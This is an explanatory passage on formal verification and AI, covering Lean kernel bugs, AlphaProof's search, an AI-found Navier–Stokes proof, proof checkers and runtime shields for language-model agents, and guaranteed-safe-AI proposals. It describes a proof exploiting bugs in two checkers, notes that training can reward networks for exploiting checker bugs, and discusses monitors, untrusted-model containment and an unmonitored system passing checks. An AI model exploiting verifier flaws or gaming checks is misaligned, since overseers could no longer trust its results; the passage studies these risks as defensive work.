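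A more powerful tactic, `simp [h]`, can replace the last three steps. It is a much larger program and may contain bugs, but a faulty proof object would still have to pass the kernel's check. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes this division of labor, in which the tactic engine proposes proofs and the kernel accepts or rejects them.

The kernel therefore has to be correct, and in July 2026 people found two serious bugs in it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin discovered the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program running alongside the kernel pass off any statement as proved. Days later, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the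 proof passed both Lean and Nanoda, an independently written checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the two programs had different bugs and one proof could exploit both.

Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance. Lean's developers released a fix within days. An honest mathematician is very unlikely to find such a flaw by accident, but training that rewards a network for passing the checker also rewards it for exploiting the checker's bugs. Independent checkers therefore matter more when AI writes the proofs. Lean Kernel Arena tests a range of checkers on valid and invalid proofs.

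### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, treats proving a theorem as a game for one player. The position is the list of known facts and remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. A transformer with three billion parameters reads the position, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search then decides which tactic to explore next. In slightly simplified form, it chooses the one with the highest score:

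score = γ^(steps left − 1) + c × prior × √(total visits) ÷ (visits to this tactic + 1)

The prior is the probability the network gives the tactic, c sets how much the search explores, and γ is a number below 1, so shorter proofs score higher. Suppose γ is 0.9, c is 1 and the search has made 16 visits. Tactic A has a prior of 0.6, 15 visits and an estimated five steps left. Tactic B has a prior of 0.2, one visit and an estimated eight steps left. A scores 0.66 + 0.15 = 0.81 and B scores 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88, so the search returns to B although A looks more promising. If that visit doesn't change the estimate for B, its score falls to 0.75 and the search goes back to A.

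Lean runs every suggested tactic, and the search discards those that fail. When a tactic splits a goal in two, as `constructor` did, both parts need a proof, and the search favours the part that looks harder.

The reward comes from Lean and involves no human judgement of style or insight. Each tactic subtracts one point until the proof is complete. After a split, only the longest branch counts, so the four-tactic proof above loses three points. This encourages the network to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

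The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had formalised, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, making several attempts at each problem. Many translations were wrong; on a test of 50 representative Olympiad problems, the final translator got 60% right on its first attempt. These errors hardly mattered for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

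AlphaProof can train further for a single very hard problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and a copy of the network trains on these and the original problem. The table shows how this extra training and longer searches affected the share of problems solved. Budgets are averages per problem, and a TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

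| Computing budget | Past Olympiad problems | University competition (Putnam) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The largest compute budget was 360,000 times the smallest and about doubled the Putnam score. The general training had already taken about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating the problems took another 100,000.

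At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, in the silver-medal range and one point short of gold. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each one it solved, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six. Some problems required finding an answer before proving it. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each of these, and on two of them AlphaProof quickly disproved at least 98% of the wrong candidates.

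### The Navier–Stokes proof

Two years later, AI systems had moved from competition questions to major open problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they do. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its energy stays finite, but a vortex spirals inwards and stretches until its speed grows without limit.

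OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well and others to prove the opposite. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them first took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and shared the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and have it verified.

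Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released proofs of several closely related results, which they had found with help from various AI models. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they had a Lean-verified proof about the Euler equations by August 22. Both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed without AI.

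### Finding a proof and checking it

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives a similar figure. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried. Simon Willison, a software developer, calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

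Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one because the kernel processes only the finished proof, not the failed attempts. If a proof has 20 steps and there are 10 plausible tactics at each, a blind search faces 10²⁰ possible sequences, while the checker checks 20 steps. Good guidance shortens the search enormously, but the search still has to try many steps that fail. The 17 hours include the time Astra took to write the formal proof, so checking alone took less. Anyone with the Lean file can repeat the check without access to OpenAI's model.

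Some proofs are slow to check because they include long calculations. Lean can run these as compiled code, which is faster, but the reader must then trust the compiler as well as the kernel. Lean lists this among the proof's assumptions.

For an overseer, the great advantage is that correctness no longer depends on understanding or trusting the network. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a tool called comparator for them. The overseer writes a file that contains only the statement, and the AI system submits a proof. Comparator then:

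- builds the proof in a sandbox, where malicious code can do no damage
- confirms that the statement and every definition behind it match the overseer's file
- runs several independently written kernels
- rejects any assumption that the overseer has not allowed

The kernel rejects a formal proof that has a gap, whereas a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may miss what the model left out.

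### What a valid proof leaves open

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Hubert and colleagues had to correct published test problems in which the assumptions contradicted each other. If a statement assumes that n is both greater than 5 and less than 5, any conclusion follows, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. The smoothness condition in the Navier–Stokes problem is important because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already produced infinite speeds in related equations using forces that were not smooth enough. A Lean statement without this condition would have been much easier to prove, and only a person comparing it with the original problem would have noticed the omission.

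The proof also doesn't show how the agents found the idea. They exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, and reading them at one per second without a break would take a month. Mathematicians can study the finished argument, and OpenAI's description of the vortex gives some intuition for it, but a formally correct proof can be very hard to read. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read".

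The check also doesn't show how a system reached its answer. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work that he and Alpöge had done using OpenAI's models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. The company can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The kernel can't settle these questions, because a borrowed proof can pass the check as well as an original one. Investigators would need training records and logs of the agents' activity.

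### Blocking actions before they happen

A failed tactic wastes a little of AlphaProof's computing time. But an agent that refunds money to the wrong account may be unable to get it back, so its actions have to be checked beforehand. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed doing this with a program called a shield, which enforces rules written in temporal logic, a notation that describes the order of events with operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually". The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before each decision or correct an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

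A good shield also blocks actions that break no rule yet but make a later breach certain. Suppose a robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and each move uses one unit of charge. If it is four moves away with five units left, another step outwards would leave it five moves away with four units. It could no longer get back, so the shield blocks that step. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) describes how software computes such a shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment. The shield permits every action after which the agent can still obey the rule, whatever the environment does. The software needs a model of everything in the environment that affects safety to compute this.

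Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, apply shields to language-model agents that follow company manuals. In their example, an agent must book a trip from Toronto to Chicago. The manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 km. It allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. The first of these rules becomes

no booking from x to y UNTIL the agent has checked the distance from x to y

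and the shield responds to the agent's attempts as follows:

| Agent's attempt | Shield's response |
|---|---|
| Book a train | Blocked: no distance check yet |
| Book a flight | Blocked for the same reason |
| Check the distance | Allowed; the result is 700 km |
| Book a business-class flight | Blocked: no urgent reason |
| Book an economy flight | Allowed |

When MENTOR blocks an action, it also suggests one that would help. Blocking alone can leave an agent stuck, as when a ban on emptying jugs left the water-jug agent with no permitted move. MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing while a required booking is missing, unless the number of actions has reached a preset limit.

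Anand and colleagues tested four open models on 51 banking tasks, running each task five times. The table shows the estimated share of tasks in which all five runs succeeded. One version of the shield sends the agent written feedback, and the other also changes the agent's token probabilities.

| Model | No shield | Written feedback | Feedback and token changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% |
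| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The weakest models gained the most. The benefit was less consistent on a set of retail tasks. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 21% to 40%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26%, which is well within the margin of error.

A stricter system, Agent-C, checks each action while the model is still writing it and makes the model try again if the action breaks a rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The perfect scores are not very surprising, because Agent-C never carries out an action that fails its check. More informatively, the agents also completed slightly more tasks, with Claude rising from 71.8% to 75.2% and GPT-5 from 66.1% to 70.6%.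 The remaining tasks were unfinished or wrong even though the agents obeyed every rule.

Shields, like formal proofs, can fail because the formal version doesn't match the intended meaning, and this problem arises more often with shields. Claude Opus 5 translated MENTOR's manuals into logic, and a second AI agent wrote test cases to expose mistakes. Anand and colleagues say that passing these tests doesn't prove that the translation is faithful. While the agent works, another language model translates each request, and any result written in ordinary language, into formal facts. If that model reads "300 km" as more than 500 km, the shield will correctly apply the rule to a false fact. MENTOR also checks only the agent's use of tools, so it can't stop the agent from telling a customer something untrue. A rule about past events is only as reliable as the record of them, which is why *Formal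 Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats trustworthy logs as a prerequisite.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious use of verification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee might be an upper limit on the probability of harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) included this kind of guaranteed safety among its research areas.

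The main objection is that nobody can make the world model and the specification good enough. A simple inequality shows what is at stake:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm according to the model + chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters

Suppose a verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The inequality then guarantees only that the chance of harm is at most about 1%. Reducing the first term to one in a billion would barely lower that bound.

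Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, describes how errors in a model's observation, memory or prediction can spread into unsafe decisions, and warns that a model's predictive accuracy doesn't establish its safety. The specification is at least as hard to get right as the model, because much of the harm an AI system could do passes through people's beliefs and relationships. *AI and World Models* (2026) accepts that the model must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. It also argues that builders must use symbolic AI or conventional software for the model, not neural networks, so that they can prove things about it. That would bring back, on a far larger scale, the difficulty of writing down knowledge by hand, which has held back systems like Soar and Cyc.

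Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, and can cover the worst case where it is uncertain. For example, a model for a factory robot can allow for a worker moving in any direction up to some maximum speed, instead of predicting where the worker will walk. A proof that the robot never hits anyone then covers every path the worker might take, but the robot will often stop unnecessarily. This reply is convincing for machines with a limited reach and well-understood physics, but much weaker for a general assistant, because nobody knows a comparable limit on what a persuasive message might lead someone to do.

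Another reply is to learn the model from data but keep it in a form that allows proofs about it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that measure how far a learned, simplified model departs from the environment. The measured error could be used directly in the inequality above, although an error measured in familiar conditions may not hold in new ones. The Singapore document also describes moving part of what a network has learned into verified code. It compares this to a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise their own mother.

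The verifier also has a theoretical limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed, sound verifier will fail to certify some sufficiently complex behaviour that complies with the rules, regardless of computing power. If the system may take only certified actions, the theorem implies that it will sometimes have to refuse a safe one, which makes it less useful but no more dangerous.

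*Containment Verification* (2026) avoids much of the need for a world model by proving something narrower. It treats the AI model as untrusted and verifies the software between the model and its tools. The guarantee holds whatever the model's aims, but it covers only rules about the actions, events and data that the software represents. It also applies to a mathematical description of that software, not to the Python code that runs. In one test, a specification passed every check even though it left the running system unmonitored. The paper proposes confirming that each safety rule applies to at least one situation that can occur. This check would also have caught the mathematics problems with contradictory assumptions.
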